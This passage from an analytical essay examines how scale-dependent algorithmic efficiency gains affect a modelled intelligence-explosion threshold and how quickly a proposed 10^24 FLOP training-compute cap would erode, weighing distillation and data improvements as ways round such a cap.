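with both rates in logarithms. Tadepalli's central values are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so r_E is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52.

For the other measure, Tadepalli converts METR's time horizons into a share of research work. In the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. This gives a value of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), against a threshold of 1.

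Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover conflicting evidence. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

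The input r_E depends on how one treats gains from scale. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models at a fixed test score and a sixth to each of three estimates from training. One of these is the 2.6× scale-invariant gain from Gundlach and colleagues, which equals only 0.09 a year. Dropping it and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise r_E to 1.24, while using 0.09 for all three would lower it to 0.73.

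However, the gain at constant compute can include gains that depend on scale. The Transformer's advantage varies with scale, but it is still about 62× for a run that stays at 10^18 FLOP. Counting all gains at that scale from 2012 to 2023 gives about 0.46 a year, and using this number instead of 0.09 would put r_E at 1.14. The model's conclusion therefore changes with which gains are counted, and the data do not show which choice is right.

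"Compute" in the model means only the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out any limit from training compute or experiments. If a freeze on training runs halved the growth of efficiency, r_E would fall to about 0.5. Such a freeze could well slow the fall in running costs, because developers often use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run. The model also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than any human, and such systems could make an explosion more likely. The 49% figure mainly shows that an explosion is possible if AI labour is the only constraint.

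### How quickly a cap on training compute erodes

Some proposals to slow AI development would cap the size of training runs. Better algorithms make such a cap less effective over time, because developers can train more capable models without exceeding it. If efficiency gains depend on larger runs, the cap stays effective for longer.

Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The proposal would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the cap alone would not limit capabilities for long, so the proposal would also restrict research on algorithms, a measure it calls controversial and normally a bad idea.

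The largest known run used about 500 times as much compute as this cap would allow. The table shows how long it would take for a run at the cap to match that run's present performance, if efficiency improved at a constant rate:

| Efficiency gain per year at the cap | Basis for the rate | Time to make up a factor of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | Best guess in Epoch AI's post, for all software progress | 2.7 years |
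| 3× | Proposed agreement | 5.7 years |
| 1.9× | Forethought's estimate at 10^18 FLOP | 10 years |
| 1.6× | Patel's experiments at 10^19 FLOP | about 13 years |
| 1.09× | Scale-invariant gains alone, 2012–2023 | about 70 years |

If the lower rates are right, the cap would be more effective and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But these rates come from runs far below 10^24 FLOP, where methods that benefit from scale help less. A new method as important as the Transformer could also use up several years of the margin at once. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the 3× assumption matters than that any particular cap would last a decade.

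Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would also make scale-dependent methods harder to discover. But a cap at 10^24 FLOP would hinder the discovery only of methods whose benefit first appears near or above that scale. The different scaling slopes of the LSTM and the Transformer, for example, were visible in experiments that used less than a millionth of that compute.

Distillation is a serious objection to relying on a cap. Epoch AI's post gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's measured abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Under the proposed cap, this saving of about 33× would equal more than three years of progress at 3× a year. The saving looks so large partly because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

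Distillation weakens a compute cap more if stronger models already exist when the cap begins, because developers can imitate them. Models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP already exist, so a developer with access to their answers could pass some of their abilities to a model below a cap set at that level. To prevent this, an agreement would have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the size of new training runs. DistilBERT is an old and small example, and the savings for current models could be different.

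Better data would also continue to weaken a cap on compute. In Patel's experiments, newer datasets brought a gain of about 1.5× a year without larger runs. Filtering may even stay useful for longer under a cap, because its benefit shrinks with scale. Josephson similarly expects limits on chips to slow progress without stopping it, and warns that gains at low levels of compute make it hard to set a regulatory threshold.

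Scale dependence creates the opposite problem for policies that let compute grow while slowing algorithmic research. Forethought cites *AI 2040*, a proposal to increase training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while holding back algorithmic progress. Over that range, a method whose advantage grew like the Transformer's over the LSTM would become about 200 times more valuable with no further research. Larger runs would also make such methods easier to notice, so restrictions on research would become harder to maintain.
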